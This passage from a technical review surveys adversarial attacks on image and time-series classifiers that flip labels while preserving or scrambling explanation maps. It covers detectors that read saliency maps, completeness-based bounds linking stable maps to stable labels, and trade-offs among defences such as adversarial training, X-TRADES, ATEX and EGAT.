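| LowVar (synthetic) | 86% | 86% | 88% | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| PAM | 60% | 60% | 61% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Epilepsy | 19% | 19% | 19% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

As with images, preserving the map didn't make the attacks less successful at changing the label. The Epilepsy result is weaker evidence than the others. About four in five attacks failed to change the label, and the agreement scores appear to average over all attacked inputs, so they mostly describe signals the model still classified correctly.

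For heartbeats, the reference was the part of the beat that the diagnosis mainly depends on. With TimeX++, TSEF changed the label in 95% of cases and scored 0.71 for agreement. The prediction-only attack scored 0.64, the same as random noise, which seldom changed the label. Checking whether the map covered that part of the beat would therefore have given an auditor little warning, even of an attacker who ignored the explanation.

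Integrated Gradients had lower agreement scores than TimeX++, but that doesn't make it safer. On heartbeats, its maps already matched the reference poorly under random noise, scoring 0.20 against 0.64 for TimeX++.

The study concludes that stable explanations are a misleading proxy for robust decisions. Its results show that an auditor can't infer from an unchanged map that the label is safe, but they aren't evidence against using stability to defend the map itself when the label is correct. The attack also had generous conditions, since it could move each point by up to 10% of the signal's range and used the gradients of both the classifier and the explainer. Because it needs those gradients, it doesn't apply directly to explainers based on sampling, such as LIME. When attacks built against TimeX++ were tried on a separately trained model with TimeX, 67% still produced the chosen label,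 but map agreement was only 0.36, compared with 0.75 for a direct attack.

### Detectors that read the map

These attackers defeat a defence that looks for abnormal explanations. *ML-LOO* (2019) found that the map of an adversarial example near the boundary between classes always differs from that of the original image. A detector doesn't have the original, but it can compute how widely the relevance scores in a map are spread and compare that with the normal spread for clean images. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) builds on this idea by training a detector on the SHAP scores of clean and attacked network traffic. Similar methods look for backdoor triggers in models that someone has tampered with.

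*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate detector. It adds random noise to an input and measures how much the class scores and the Integrated Gradients map change. It then compares both changes with thresholds learned from 5,000 clean inputs, so it needs no examples of attacks.

PASA's detection rates varied widely with the attack and the classifier. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, it caught 99% of the images from one standard attack on an ImageNet classifier, but only 4% from another attack with the same limit on pixel changes. Against a third attack on two classifiers of the same small colour photographs, it caught 82% on one and 7% on the other. On handwritten digits, it caught 2%. Simpler detectors could do even worse. Bhusal and colleagues built a version of the ML-LOO detector that learns only from clean images, and it performed little better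 than chance on the small photographs.

None of these rates comes from an attacker who tried to preserve the map. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), which proposes a way of smoothing explanations, notes that ADV² can evade map-based detection by making the attacked image's map resemble the clean image's map. Bhusal and colleagues did consider an attacker who knows about PASA and targets both of its signals. They report that this attack takes more computation and that PASA remains competitive.

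Another detector, AmI, uses interpretability techniques to find the neurons that matter for recognising a face, amplifies them in a copy of the network, and rejects any image on which the copy and the original disagree. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced its detection rate to 0% with untargeted attacks, even when the attacks were not designed to evade it. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replied that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and, with different ones, still works against Carlini's attack. The 0% result is therefore less general, but a defender would have to choose the settings before seeing the attack.

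Detectors that ignore heat maps can still catch attacks that preserve them. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that smooths the image and checks whether the prediction changes. It caught about 99% of ADV² images, slightly more than it caught from the prediction-only attack. After they adapted ADV² to this detector, the rate fell to 17% for images built against MASK and 3% for those built against RTS, while the maps stayed about as close to the originals as before. A high detection rate against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector is therefore poor evidence of safety.

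Maps can also change when an attack fails. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a phishing detector based on decision trees. The attack barely reduced the detector's accuracy, but the SHAP scores drifted, mostly at the smallest perturbations. Their index measures drift relative to the model's own maximum, so it doesn't show how large the drift was. If the drift was large, an alarm based on changed explanations would also go off for many correctly labelled inputs.

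### How far detection conflicts with stability

A detector that reads maps needs attacks to leave a mark on them, and stability limits how large that mark can be. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the standard deviation of a map's relevance scores, $s(h(x))$, exceeds a threshold $t$. If distance between maps is the root-mean-square difference, moving a map by $\varepsilon$ changes its standard deviation by at most $\varepsilon$. Under stability for all nearby pairs, every attacked input $x'$ within the radius then satisfies

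$$s(h(x')) \le s(h(x)) + \varepsilon$$

The detector can catch the attack only if the original input already scored above $t - \varepsilon$. Suppose 1% of clean inputs score above $t$, which makes the false-alarm rate 1%, and 3% score above $t - \varepsilon$. The detector then catches at most 3% of attacks on such inputs. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this maximum approaches the false-alarm rate, and the detector becomes no better than guessing. This kind of stability therefore helps even a prediction-only attacker, who makes no effort to preserve the map.

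If the attacker can flip the labels within the radius, this kind of detector cannot achieve a detection rate above the limit when stability holds for all nearby pairs. The limit does not apply to detectors that use other information. PASA, for example, could still use the change in the class scores.

Stability within a class imposes no such limit, so any conflict there would be a side effect of particular methods. In PASA's tests on colour photographs, for example, noise changed the maps of attacked images *less* than those of clean ones, so an unusually steady map was the sign of an attack. A smoothing method that made clean maps equally steady would remove this sign. None of the studies above measured both attackers on the same model with and without a stability defence, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

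A detector can also have a provable guarantee. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains classifiers that run a model on many random groups of features and take a vote. If an attacker modifies at most $T$ features and flips the label, EnsembleSHAP guarantees a minimum number of modified features among the top-ranked ones. This is possible because the attacker can change only the votes of groups that contain a modified feature. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 groups vote "malicious" and 300 vote "benign". To flip the result, the attacker must change the votes of at least 201 groups, all of which must contain a modified feature. An explanation that credits features for their groups' votes is therefore very likely to rank some of the modified features highly.

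This guarantee concerns whether the explanation points to the features that caused the flip, which isn't addressed by only requiring the explanation to change when the label does. It applies only when the label changes, so it allows stable maps within a class. But it covers only attackers who modify a limited number of features, so it suits malware with a few added web addresses much better than an image attack that slightly alters every pixel.

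## Explanations whose scores must add up to the prediction

EnsembleSHAP ties its relevance scores to the votes that decide the label. In several common explainers the link is looser, and the relevance scores must only add up to the class score, apart from a constant. If the relevance map barely changes, the class score can barely change either, so a stability defence would also restrict an attacker who wants to flip the label without changing the map. This is the strongest argument that the conflict can be removed.

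### Completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients and proved that it has this property, which they call completeness. Let $h(x, c)$ be the map that explains the score of class $c$, and let $b$ be the reference input. Completeness means that

$$\sum_i h_i(x, c) = f_c(x) - f_c(b)$$

If a photograph has a dog score of 0.9 and the all-black reference image has a dog score of 0.1, the relevance scores in the dog map add up to 0.8. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the gradients along a path gives the total change in the score. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, so the total is slightly off.

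Plain gradient maps aren't complete. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a one-feature model whose score rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives the feature no relevance, even though it accounts for the whole score. Integrated Gradients gives it a relevance of 1.

### From a stable map to a stable label

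Suppose that changing $x$ to $x'$ moves the map of class $c$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in summed absolute value. The reference score cancels, so

$$|f_c(x) - f_c(x')| = \Big|\sum_i \big(h_i(x, c) - h_i(x', c)\big)\Big| \le \sum_i |h_i(x, c) - h_i(x', c)| \le \varepsilon$$

If an attacker lowers the dog score from 0.9 to 0.2, the dog map's total falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so the map must change by at least 0.7. If a defender guarantees that no nearby input changes the map by more than 0.3, the dog score therefore stays at 0.6 or above. If the scores are probabilities, no other class can exceed 0.4, and the label stays "dog".

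The same reasoning applies to any input whose top probability exceeds 0.5 by more than $\varepsilon$. For these inputs, the stability that defends against scrambled maps also guarantees that no input within the radius has a different label, which stops both explanation-preserving and dual attackers.

Stability within a class is enough for this if the model's scores vary continuously. As the photograph changes gradually into the attacker's version, every image before the label flips is classified as a dog, so stability keeps its dog score at 0.6 or above. Another class can overtake only once the dog score has fallen to 0.5, and a continuous score can't jump there from 0.6, so the label can't flip.

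The guarantee is weak near the boundary between classes. If a dog score of 0.51 falls to 0.49 and the label flips, completeness requires only a 0.02 change in the map. So completeness doesn't ensure that every flip changes the map by a fixed amount $\tau$, and requiring such a change can still contradict stability for all nearby pairs.

The change that completeness forces in the map's total is also of little use for detecting attacks, because that total is the class score minus a constant, and the system could print the score next to the label. Completeness helps the defender mainly by making the labels stable whenever the maps are.

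### Where the bound fails

The bound applies to the raw relevance scores, but people usually see rescaled ones. Suppose three features have relevance scores of 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, and the attack reduces each to an eighth of its value, giving 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The map has changed by exactly 0.7, as the bound requires. But once software scales each map to run from 0 to 1, both become 1, 0.4 and 0. The analyst sees the same map even though the dog score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.2.

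The positive factor in Noppel's robustness notions leaves the same gap. With this factor, $\gamma$, written out, the similar constraint requires only that

$$d\big(h(x), \gamma\, h(x')\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

In the example, $\gamma = 8$ makes the two maps identical, so they satisfy even the equal constraint. Allowing this scaling leaves only a very weak bound. A positive factor can't make a negative or zero total positive, so if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.8, the dog score must stay above the reference score of 0.1. With several classes, the label can flip long before the dog score falls to 0.1.

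None of the twelve notions therefore gives the full bound as Noppel defines them. If the defender drops the free factor and measures distance in summed absolute value, completeness makes the constraints on nearby inputs considerably stronger:

- **Similar:** the class score can change by at most $\varepsilon$ within the radius.
- **Lipschitz:** the class score can change by at most $K$ times the distance between the inputs.
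- **Equal:** the class score can't change at all, so on a connected input space the model must give every input the same score.

These statements assume that both maps explain the same class, so they hold only for pairs of inputs with the same label. The continuity argument can still protect confident predictions, though.

The choice of distance measure also matters. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so a total change of 0.7 averages about 0.000014 per pixel. The attack by Zhang and colleagues, which kept average changes per pixel small on maps scaled from 0 to 1, is therefore consistent with the bound. Two top-ten lists can also still overlap completely, because shrinking every relevance score equally keeps the scores in the same order.

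GradCAM usually isn't complete, because in networks with several layers after the activation grids, its scores needn't add up to the class score. It also normally sets negative values to zero, so if an attack leaves 0.8 of evidence for "dog" in place and adds 0.7 of evidence against it elsewhere, the final map doesn't change. This limits how far the bound applies to recent defences that use GradCAM, such as *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) and the adversarial training that Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*.

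The reference input must also stay fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists blurred images among the common references. If the reference is a blurred copy of the input, an attack on the input also changes the reference, and the class score can then change more than the map does.

Many systems show a map only for the predicted class, which creates another gap. After the attack, the analyst sees a cat map instead of a dog map. If the cat score is 0.1 for the reference image and 0.8 for the altered photograph, the cat map adds up to 0.7, only 0.1 less than the old dog map. Completeness allows the two maps to look almost the same, so the analyst may learn nothing by comparing them. A guarantee that maps stay stable within a class would still protect a confident label, because every image before the flip would show a dog map. But that guarantee has to cover the whole region around the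 photograph, and comparing two maps can't establish it.

### Comparing the maps of two classes

Scores that aren't probabilities cause a further problem. Most neural networks compute raw scores with no upper limit, called logits, and then convert them into probabilities. If the logits are 10 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", an attacker can flip the label by raising the cat score to 11 and leaving the dog score at 10. The cat map must then change by at least 9, but the dog map needn't change at all.

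Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, proposed comparing the maps of both classes before and after the attack. They had noticed that an ordinary attack that made a network mistake a monkey for a fish weakened the monkey map and strengthened the fish map. Earlier studies had found it easy to hide attacks from explainers, and Boopathy and colleagues attributed this to comparing the maps of only one class. If $y$ is the original label and $y'$ the new one, their measure is

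$$D(x, x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert h(x, y) - h(x', y) \rVert_1 + \lVert h(x, y') - h(x', y') \rVert_1\Big)$$

They proved that if the explainer is complete, every attack that flips the label from $y$ to $y'$ satisfies

$$D(x, x') \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

A class's score can't change by more than its map does. To flip the label, the fall in the original class's score and the rise in the new class's score must together close the original gap between them. In the example the gap is 8, so $D$ must be at least 4. This minimum depends only on the original input, so the attacker can't get below it by using a larger perturbation.

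The theorem also holds if each map adds up to the same increasing function of the class score for every input and class. That covers a fixed change of units, but not scaling each map to run from 0 to 1, which uses a different factor for each map.

Boopathy and colleagues tested how well attackers could hide by searching for attacks that flipped the label while changing the maps as little as possible. They used CAM, a complete explainer, on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and a subset of ImageNet. The table gives the average change that remained, relative to the range of the original map.

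| Dataset | Attacker hides from one map | Attacker hides from both maps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.07 | 3.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.95 | 2.50 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 49.3 | 62.0 |

Hiding from both maps was modestly harder, by 6% to 28%, but with Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 there was almost no difference (4.95 against 4.98). The two-class measure had a clearer advantage when the attacker could make larger changes to the image. With CAM, the remaining change was about three times as sensitive to the attacker's budget under the one-class measure as under the two-class measure.

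The theorem's limit is also close to the values measured in practice. On a small CIFAR-10 model, the median value of $D$ was 4.36 and the median limit was 3.54. A defender therefore can't count on attacks changing the maps by much more than the theorem requires.

One map of the difference between the scores could serve the same purpose as two maps and give the analyst less to read. In the example, the dog score minus the cat score goes from 8 to 0 or less, so the total of a complete dog-minus-cat map must fall by at least 8. The order of subtraction has to stay the same after the flip, because the scores would again contribute a positive amount to the total of a cat-minus-dog map.

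*DiffGradCAM* (2025) uses a similar idea, explaining the true class's score minus a combination of the competing scores. When it subtracted the average of the competing scores, it could reproduce GradCAM's maps on ordinary models and was significantly harder to manipulate. But the manipulation came from training the model to produce misleading maps, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks that change only the input. The theorem also doesn't automatically apply to this method, because it builds on GradCAM.

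### Training models to keep both maps stable

The theorem suggests a defence: if training keeps changes to the maps below half the gap between the scores, the label can't flip. Boopathy and colleagues trained models to minimise

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le r} \tilde{D}(x, x + \delta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image, and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.01. The developer doesn't know which wrong label an attacker will choose, so $\tilde{D}$ covers all the other classes and gives more weight to those with a higher predicted probability on the altered image.

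They called this method Int. A variant, Int2, penalises changes in the maps under the perturbation that most increases the classification loss, instead of the one that most changes the maps. Unlike adversarial training, neither method trains the model to label altered images correctly.

The table shows accuracy when an attacker tries to flip the label, and map agreement when an attacker tries to scramble the CAM without changing the label. Map agreement is the rank correlation between the attacked and original maps, where 1 means the same order. The attacks used the same perturbation limit as training.

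| Training | MNIST: accuracy under attack | MNIST: map agreement | CIFAR-10: accuracy without attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | −0.09 | 76.5% | 6% |
| Adversarial | 89% | 0.86 | 72% | 17% |
| Int, true class only | 12.5% | 0.69 | 68.5% | 6.5% |
| Int | 79% | 0.91 | 73.5% | 27% |
| Int2 | 84.5% | 0.92 | 69% | 29% |
| Int2 plus adversarial | 84% | 0.93 | 68% | 33.5% |

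On MNIST, keeping the maps stable protected both the maps and the labels. This also limits attackers who must flip the label while preserving the explanation, because they can't succeed more often than attackers who only need to flip the label. Accuracy under attack fell from 79% to 12.5% in the one-class version, which leaves out the other classes' maps. This supports the theorem's emphasis on two classes.

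These results are strong evidence against the idea that stability must help explanation-preserving attackers, but they aren't a guarantee. Each figure comes from 200 test images and a particular attack, and a better attack might flip predictions that this one didn't. Accuracy fell as the attack grew larger or ran for more steps, which makes it less likely that the defence merely made the attack's gradients useless.

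The defence also reduced accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, Int correctly classified 66% of unaltered images, compared with 77% for ordinary training and 79% for adversarial training. For complete maps of the relevant classes, the experiments therefore suggest a shared loss of accuracy rather than an adverse side effect.

### Why robust labels don't guarantee stable maps

The bound doesn't work in reverse. A class score can stay the same while the map changes completely, as long as increases in some relevance scores cancel decreases in others. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, showed what this means for adversarial training. They used Integrated Gradients to divide the change in the loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the features. By completeness, these contributions add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$. Adding their worst-case total to the ordinary loss gives

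$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'}\big(\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big) = \max_{x'} \ell(x')$$

This is the usual objective of adversarial training, so that training already limits the total but can leave large changes within the map that offset each other. One-layer classifiers are an exception because the worst perturbation for them moves every feature in the direction that increases the loss. No contributions cancel, so training for robust labels also stabilises the maps. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) likewise used completeness to link its training method for stable maps to the objective of adversarial training.

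For deeper networks, Chen, Wu and colleagues penalised the size of the individual contributions instead of their total. They reported that their methods made maps more stable than adversarial training did, while protecting labels about as well. But Boopathy and colleagues found that, on MNIST, the version using only this penalty kept 90.5% accuracy under a 10-step attack and only 0.5% under a 100-step attack. They had approximated Integrated Gradients with 5 steps instead of the original 10, which may have weakened the defence.

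This failure is consistent with the bound, because completeness protects a label only if training makes the map changes small enough, and Chen, Wu and colleagues observed that their penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training stopped. Integrated Gradients also slows training. Boopathy and colleagues found that methods based on it took at least four times as long per pass through the data as Int, so they left these methods out of the tests on their larger networks.

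Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, challenged the broader belief that robust labels and robust explanations go together. They trained CIFAR-10 models with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with adjustable strength, and then tried to make each image's explanation map resemble another image's. The strongest training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 35%. The maps also ended up further from the attacker's target, but they had started further away. The attack reduced the squared distance to the target by 40% on the ordinary model and by 38% on the most robust one, so the stronger training barely made the maps harder to manipulate.

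They also developed a training method that made explanations less robust without affecting the robustness of the labels. This is good evidence that a defender can't infer stable maps from stable labels. It is consistent with Boopathy and colleagues' theorem, which shows that stable maps imply stable labels when the maps of both classes are complete. Their proof shows that a label can't flip if those maps change by less than half the original gap between the scores.

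## Training against one attack goal and testing against the others

The guarantees from completeness don't cover GradCAM maps as people usually see them, so finding out whether defences of these maps conflict means training a model against one attacker and then testing it against the others. Hahnemann and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind so far.

### How the experiment works

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and three trained copies of ResNet20, a small image network. On average, the copies labelled 91.9% of unaltered test images correctly. GradCAM produced the explanation maps. The attacker knew the model fully and could change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range.

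The attacks were prediction-only, explanation-preserving, prediction-preserving or dual. The last two kinds each had two versions, one that moved the explanation map as far as possible from the original and one that tried to make it highlight a square. Attackers who wanted to change the label accepted any wrong class.

The first version of the attack was too weak. It increased the model's error on the correct class while controlling the map, but the error term grew so large that it outweighed the map term, and the explanation-preserving attack left undefended models with 63% accuracy. Targeting the highest-scoring wrong class instead reduced accuracy to 0%. Hahnemann and colleagues then retuned the attacks for every defended model, which makes it less likely that a defence looked good only because the attack was poorly tuned to it.

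They compared nine defences. Three are forms of ordinary adversarial training, which ignores the maps:

- **PGD-AT** trains the model to label attacked images correctly.
- **TRADES** trains on unaltered images and penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and its attacked version.
- **MART** combines the two ideas and gives the penalty more weight on images that the model finds difficult.

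Three more, X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART, add penalties for changes in the map. X-PGD-AT, for example, minimises

$$\ell(f(x'), y) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x'), h_0(x)\big)$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $h_0(x)$ is the map that the original model gave the unaltered image. The defender has to choose which attack produces $x'$, so there is a separate model for each attack goal. The last three defences, ATEX, CRC and RAR, come from earlier work on stable maps.

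This section uses four measurements. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still labels correctly. The fooling rate is the share of maps that come close enough to the attacker's square, with a threshold based on seven people's judgements. Vulnerability is the mean squared difference between the maps of an image before and after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fidelity is the mean squared difference between the original model's map and the defended model's map of the same unaltered image, so a low value is good despite the name. It detects defences that make maps stable by making them all alike.

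However, fidelity only measures how closely the new maps match the old ones, not whether the new maps describe the new model correctly. If a defended model relies on different features, an accurate map of it should differ from the old one.

### What carries over to other attacks

The table shows how models trained against one attack performed against two others. Map change is the vulnerability measure, and the prediction-preserving and dual attacks are the untargeted versions. Without any defence, the explanation-preserving attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and the prediction-preserving attack changed the map by 0.329.

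| Attack used in training | X-PGD-AT: accuracy, explanation-preserving attack | X-PGD-AT: map change, explanation-preserving attack | X-PGD-AT: map change, prediction-preserving attack | X-TRADES: accuracy, explanation-preserving attack | X-TRADES: map change, explanation-preserving attack | X-TRADES: map change, prediction-preserving attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 27.9% | 0.018 | 0.024 | 22.0% | 0.007 | 0.013 |
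| Explanation-preserving | 36.7% | 0.012 | 0.019 | 31.8% | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| Prediction-preserving | 0.0% | 0.004 | 0.303 | 14.7% | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| Dual | 27.4% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 31.0% | 0.009 | 0.021 |

Training against any attack that changes the label also protected the maps against attacks that preserve it. Training only on label-preserving attacks did not protect against label changes, because these attacks push the model towards the correct label and so do little to make it resist a change.

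X-PGD-AT also failed against the attack used in its training. The map changed by 0.303, almost as much as without a defence. Hahnemann and colleagues searched for better settings and found none that worked. But X-TRADES cut the change to 0.037 with the same training attack, so the failure comes from particular training methods and settings rather than from the goal of stable maps.

Defenders don't seem to need to guess which map the attacker wants. Models trained on dual attacks that highlighted the left half of the image also resisted attacks that highlighted the right half, and vice versa. The fooling rate never exceeded 1%.

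Ordinary adversarial training protected the maps well, which is the most surprising result. The fooling rate in the next table is for attackers who keep the label and aim for the square. X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES, X-MART and RAR were trained on that attack.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy, explanation-preserving attack | Fooling rate | Fidelity (lower is better) | Seconds per training pass |
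|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0 | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 35.0% | 0.3% | 0.044 | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 31.2% | 0.3% | 0.036 | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 0.047 | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.099 | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.045 | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 13.4% | 69.2% | 0.095 | 606 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 0.3% | 98.3% | 0.093 | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 0.050 | 757 |
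| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 38.4% | 0.108 | 120 |

Part of this fits the earlier argument about margins, because explanation-preserving and dual attacks fail when the label resists flipping. But margins don't explain why the maps also resisted attackers who left the label unchanged. Hahnemann and colleagues say the cause remains unclear. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, point out that most earlier work on better maps changed the explainer and didn't settle how training affects the maps.

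The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, in which stronger TRADES training barely hindered an attacker who imitated another image's map. Part of the reason may be that a square is harder to reach than a natural-looking map, but that wouldn't explain why TRADES also reduced the map change under the untargeted attack from 0.329 to 0.023. Until someone runs both tests on the same models and explainers, it would be unwise to assume that adversarial training protects every kind of map.

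PGD-AT also leaves many labels unprotected. The model trained with it labelled 76.1% of unaltered images correctly but only 35.0% under the explanation-preserving attack, so the attacker flipped more than half of the correct labels. The average map change was just 0.017, but this includes images on which the attack failed. The change on images where it succeeded could be larger or smaller.

The reported accuracy under prediction-only attacks is too high. For PGD-AT it was 45.5%, but a prediction-only attacker could cut this to 35.0% by reusing the explanation-preserving attacker's images.

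### Does stability training help the explanation-preserving attacker?

This experiment can't show whether a defence makes the explanation-preserving attack noticeably more successful, because on undefended models the attack already flipped every label while changing the explanation map by no more than 0.001.

A side effect would be easier to see with an attack that succeeds less often on undefended models. In a separate experiment with the same dataset, network type and perturbation limit, Noppel tried to force one chosen class while preserving the GradCAM map. The undefended models predicted that class for only 31% of the images, including the roughly 10% that belonged to it anyway. A higher figure after stability training would be good evidence of an adverse side effect, but Noppel didn't try the attack on defended models.

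The training objectives give some reason to expect a conflict. X-PGD-AT's map penalty pulls the attacked image's map towards the original, which is also what an explanation-preserving attacker wants. Only the other term, which trains the model to keep the correct label, works against that attacker. Hahnemann and colleagues nonetheless treat a small map change as good for the defender under every attack, including this one. None of the nine defences requires the map to change when the label flips, so the experiment doesn't test whether a trained model can meet that requirement and also remain stable.

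The prediction-only attacks are more informative because these attackers ignore the map, so any change in it is a side effect that a detector might pick up. The average change was 0.061 on undefended models, 0.032 with ATEX and 0.038 with X-TRADES trained on the square. The attacks still cut accuracy from 87.8% to 10.6% with ATEX and from 88.1% to 9.6% with X-TRADES. Both defences made the map harder to scramble, but they also reduced the change that a detector might use to spot a prediction-only attack.

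This looks like an adverse side effect, but the evidence is weak. ATEX made almost no difference to structural similarity, another measure, on which 1 means identical. The attacked map's similarity to the original was 0.51 with ATEX and 0.48 without a defence. With CRC, the trace grew to 0.116. PGD-AT reduced it to 0.035, but that figure is hard to interpret because PGD-AT also prevented many of the flips.

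X-TRADES also shows that a model can have stable maps and fragile labels. When Boopathy and colleagues trained models to keep the maps of two classes stable, the labels became more robust too. X-TRADES stabilised only one GradCAM map per image, scaled from 0 to 1, and its accuracy under the explanation-preserving attack was 2.9%. The theory of complete maps would predict this difference, but the training methods also differed in other ways.

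### What the protection costs

Ordinary adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 12 to 17 percentage points. Across all the defences and training attacks, the loss ranged from about 4 to 22 points. A defender who worries only about scrambled maps could therefore prefer X-TRADES, which kept 88.1% accuracy, to TRADES, which kept 79.8%. However, almost any attacker can flip the labels that a model trained with X-TRADES assigns.

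Ordinary adversarial training (PGD-AT) also took the least computing time, at about a minute and a half per pass through the training data on two graphics cards. The versions that penalise map changes took around ten minutes per pass, because each attack needs more steps and each step has to compute a map. ATEX took more than twelve minutes per pass and ran for 200 passes, which is about 42 hours in total. PGD-AT ran for only 10 passes, or about 15 minutes.

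The whole study would take about 16,320 hours on a single high-end graphics card. Hahnemann and colleagues say this is why they used a simple dataset, one small network and one explainer. They expect their findings to hold for larger models and datasets but haven't tested this. The results also don't rule out that a better attack would do more damage.

### Why the older stability methods did worse

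ATEX comes from Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*. It starts with an image's gradient map $\varphi$, treated as a direction in the space of images. It moves the image a little way along that direction, then sideways at a right angle to it, and trains the model to give the same prediction before and after the sideways step. If sideways steps never change the prediction, the score near the image depends only on the position along $\varphi$:

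$$f(x) = \sigma(\varphi^\top x)$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function. The gradient is then $\sigma'(\varphi^\top x)\,\varphi$, which always points in the same direction, so the relative importance of the features can't change.

Tang and colleagues tested ATEX on small greyscale images of digits and clothing. Under their strongest untargeted attack on the clothing images, the most relevant pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 70% with ATEX and by 48% for a model that had only a smoother activation function. These were gradient maps, and the model had a different architecture. Noppel notes that published ATEX settings existed only for LeNet, an older type of network, so unsuitable settings may partly explain ATEX's poor performance on ResNet20.

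In a two-class model, the ideal that ATEX aims for would help an explanation-preserving attacker. Tang and colleagues measure importance by absolute values, which don't distinguish the two classes, so the importance map would be the same on both sides of the decision boundary. With more classes, each class can have its own direction, and the map can change with the label.

Tang and colleagues also argued that stable explanations make adversarial training more effective. They proved that a simple gradient attack moves the input along the same line as the gradient map. An unstable map therefore suggests that attacks could come from many directions, and adversarial training has to cover them all. In their experiments, adversarial training worked better after more rounds of ATEX, but they tested this only with a one-step attack. Hahnemann and colleagues used ATEX without adversarial training,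 so its 2.6% accuracy doesn't refute the claim.

CRC compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly altered copy, and penalises differences in direction and length. Random changes take little compute to generate but seldom come near the worst case an attacker would look for. Earlier tests of CRC covered several explainers but not GradCAM.

Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR), by Chen, Wu and colleagues, originally used Integrated Gradients. For GradCAM, Hahnemann and colleagues replaced its penalty with the distance between the maps of the unaltered and attacked images. Both maps come from the model being trained, so the penalty doesn't keep them close to the original maps, and it would be zero if the model gave every image the same map. This version's failure is therefore only weak evidence against the original method.

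### Training maps to be correct as well as stable

A stable map can still highlight the wrong part of an image. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* tries to prevent this with EGAT, which trains the model to keep its predictions and GradCAM maps steady under attack and pulls each map towards a reference map of where relevance should lie. Drawing these references by hand takes a lot of work, so EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the image, assuming that brightness and contrast often mark out the object. This assumption is crude, because for a dark animal on snow the reference gives the snow more relevance than the animal.

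The researchers tested EGAT on eight sets of photographs, including wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, with a larger network and a smaller perturbation limit of 0.02. On one set, accuracy under attack was 56%, compared with 7% for the best competing method. Accuracy on unaltered images was at most about 1 point lower than with ordinary training, so the large losses on CIFAR-10 aren't inevitable. Training took 16% longer. The competing methods didn't include PGD-AT or TRADES, so it's hard to tell how much EGAT adds to ordinary adversarial training.

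The study's own comparison suggests the reference maps add little robustness. Without them, accuracy under attack was the same or higher on six of the eight sets. They didn't reliably improve the explanations either. One test removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. A larger fall suggests the explanation identifies features the model uses. The reference maps improved this score on four sets and worsened it on the other four.

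All the attacks in these tests targeted the prediction. A few example heat maps stayed on the object during such attacks, but the tests didn't measure what happens when an attacker deliberately scrambles or preserves the map.

EGAT's reference map could also help an attacker who wants to preserve the explanation. The greyscale copy hardly changes under a small perturbation and is the same whichever class the model predicts. The more closely the explanation maps match it, the less they can reveal about a flipped label. Hand-labelled maps raised accuracy on photographs from an unfamiliar source from 47% to 57% in one test, but better references like these wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because an outline of a dog stays the same when the model classifies the dog as a cat.

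## Explanations that tell people how to change a decision

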